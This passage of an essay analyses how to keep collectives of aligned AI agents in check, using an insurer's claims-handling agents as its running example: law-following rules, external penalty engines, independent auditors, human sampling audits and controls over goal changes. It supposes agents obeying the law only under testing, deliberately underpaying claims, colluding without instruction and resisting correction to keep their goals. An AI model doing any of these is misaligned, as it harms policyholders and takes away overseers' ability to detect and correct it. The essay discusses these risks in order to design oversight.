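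Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that the law already recognises some bodies that have duties without being full legal persons. She is more doubtful about the technical side, because an agent might obey the law during testing and stop later.

Whether law-following agents can be perfectly aligned depends on what they want. Suppose two handlers could settle a claim more accurately if one of them illegally read the policyholder's medical records. If each has the rule "I don't break the law", the "I" refers to a different handler in each case. Handler A would rather that B read the records, and B would rather that A did, so their preferences conflict. The rule "nobody in the department breaks the law" would remove this conflict, but a handler might then break a minor law to stop a colleague from breaking a more serious one.

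The self-referring rule is probably safer, because nobody can get an agent to break it by appealing to the greater good. It reintroduces only a little divergence, since in this case both handlers refuse. The proposal is meant to create a larger divergence between the agents and a principal who wants something illegal.

Agents that follow the law protect people only as well as the law does. An insurer can treat its customers badly without breaking any law, and a leader who controls the legislature can legalise an order before he gives it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, therefore includes a broader duty to refuse to help concentrate power in illegitimate ways, even if Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses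 to fire on peaceful protesters. The duty covers a coup that the leader has made legal, but "illegitimate" is harder to interpret than "illegal", and instances of one model would tend to misinterpret it in the same way.

### Public rules with penalties

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, don't want safety to depend on what agents have learned to want. They would put the restraint outside the agents, in three parts:

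- A manifest lists the rules in a form that both agents and software can read.
- A governance graph shows what standing an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and what moves it from one to another.
- A governance engine compares the public record of agents' actions with the manifest and applies the penalties.

Regulators could inspect the rules without access to the models. The penalties change what each agent gains. If *u*ᵢ(*a*) is agent *i*'s payoff when the agents together do *a*, and *S*ᵢ(*a*) is its penalty, then its new payoff is

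*u*ᵢ(*a*) − *S*ᵢ(*a*).

No agent has a reason to break a rule if the penalty is larger than anything it could gain by doing so.

Pierucci and colleagues designed this for agents with mixed motives, where each gains by acting in ways that harm the group. In a perfectly aligned collective, all members have the same payoff, *u*(*a*). Suppose an illegal scheme is worth 100 to the shared goal, and the engine imposes a penalty of 120 on the handler that carries it out. If handlers care about their own penalties, the one that acts gets −20, while each of the others still gets 100. Every handler then wants another handler to carry out the scheme, so the penalty has created a conflict of interest. If handlers don't care about their own penalties, the scheme goes ahead.

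A penalty can avoid both results if it reduces the shared payoff. All 100 agents would then lose 20 from the scheme, so they would all reject it and stay aligned. But the designer has to know the shared goal to find a penalty that harms it.

The governance graph can also restrict what an agent with a certain standing can do, which works whatever the agent's goal is. Suspending one of 80 identical handlers achieves little, because the others can take over its work. The rules would have to restrict the whole department, for instance by blocking all large payments until somebody has investigated. The engine that enforces the rules must also be outside the collective, since an enforcer that shared a bad goal would ignore violations.

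### Auditors with a different principal

A more direct way to restore Madison's check is to give some agents a different goal. The insurer's 12 auditors could work for the policyholders, while the 80 handlers and 8 managers continued to work for the insurer. By Madison's reasoning, the insurer should not choose or train these auditors, or control their computing budget, which is the closest thing they have to pay.

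This gives up perfect alignment, so some of the problems of conflict return. Auditors who wanted larger payments might exaggerate the handlers' mistakes, and handlers might send auditors only what the rules required. Sourbut and colleagues' games show that even small differences between goals can cause large losses. The insurer can limit the damage by setting only the auditors against the rest, so that handlers and managers can still trust one another.

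Madison also wanted officeholders to be attached to their own powers. An AI auditor with this attachment would resist if the insurer wrongly cut off its access to files, but it might also resist if the policyholders rightly decided to replace it. AI developers therefore have good reason not to build agents that cling to their positions. The policyholders could instead have a contract under which only they can remove the auditors, and enforce it in court if necessary. The auditors would then not need a personal motive to defend their powers, because the policyholders already have one: their own money is at stake.

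Giving agents different principals does not guarantee that they will compete. Pierucci and colleagues cite market experiments in which language-model agents divided up products or competed less without being told to collude. Having a different principal also does not make an auditor's mistakes independent. If the auditors run on the same model as the handlers, they may sincerely defend the policyholders and still misread the same groundwater map as the handlers.

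### People outside the collective

The insurer could leave all its agents aligned and have people check them. The 80 handlers each settle ten claims a day, or 800 in total. Suppose a human auditor re-examines 20 of these each day, chosen at random, which makes 400 in a month of 20 working days. The auditor's chance of seeing at least one deliberately underpaid claim that month is 98% (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) if the agents underpay one claim in 100, but only 4% if they underpay one in 10,000.

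Sampling an underpaid claim is not enough to reveal the underpayment if all the evidence comes from the agents that underpaid it. The PCAOB suggests getting other evidence, for example by making unannounced visits or talking to major customers directly. A human auditor could likewise phone the policyholder or look at the cellar.

The insurer could go further and require a person to approve every payment. But someone reviewing 800 payments in an eight-hour day would have 36 seconds for each, and would probably approve almost everything. Human approval is more useful for a few very important decisions, such as a change in how the department interprets its policies.

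This arrangement does not make the agents diverge from one another, but any conflict between them and the people who check them remains. The agents would usually be faster and better informed than those people, so the check works best where the agents cannot continue without a person, just as a leader once could not continue without soldiers. With this check, the insurer loses some of the speed for which it bought the agents.

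### Whether good goals make checks unnecessary

Madison wrote that a government of angels would need no controls. A collective of perfectly aligned agents with good goals looks much like such a government, so checking it may seem wasteful.

The claim is partly right. If everyone could be certain that the goals were good, checks against abuse would cost money without doing any good, and they could do harm, because a person who can block a bad decision can usually block a good one too. But agents with good goals can still make mistakes. The agents that deducted wear twice all had the goal of settling the claims correctly, and a check against error would have helped them do so.

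People also disagree about which goals are good. They may all want an insurance claim settled correctly but disagree about what that means when the policy is ambiguous. If a policy covers "sudden" leaks and a pipe has dripped for three days, a generous reading helps the claimant, while a strict one keeps premiums lower for everybody else. The agents may all agree on one reading, but only because somebody chose it, trained them on it or left them to work it out from examples. If the insurer alone made that choice, perfectly aligned agents will follow it in every case.

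Madison considered a similar solution to the problem that a majority may oppress a minority, which was to protect the minority with a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He called this "a precarious security", because such a ruler might take the majority's side or turn against both. He preferred a society with so many different interests that an unjust majority would be hard to assemble. A collective whose goals nobody else can influence is in the position of the hereditary ruler, however well it has behaved so far. An article on the legal website Lawfare makes a related criticism of Claude's constitution, that it does not set out to limit rulers to protect the people they rule, as a political constitution does.

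Even goals that everyone accepts today may need correction when the law changes or somebody notices an unintended consequence. An agent has a reason to resist correction, because a future in which it pursues a different goal will usually look worse by the standard of its present one. Pierucci and colleagues list keeping one's present goals among the aims that are useful for almost any final goal. *Claude's new constitution*, a summary of Anthropic's document, asks models not to undermine "appropriate human mechanisms" for overseeing AI during the current phase of development. An insurer could build this willingness to accept oversight into all 100 of its agents without making them disagree with one another.

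Even if the agents accept correction, someone must decide who may correct them. If one executive can change the goal of every agent with a single update, he has more control over the department than any human manager had, because none of them will object to the new goal. Checks against abuse are therefore still needed, even if the present goal is good. The insurer could require both its own board and an outside body, such as the regulator, to approve any change to the goal. Waiting for both could be dangerous in an emergency, so either should be able to stop the department alone. Stopping it would delay payments to policyholders, but a delay is easier to put right than a goal that one person has changed in secret.
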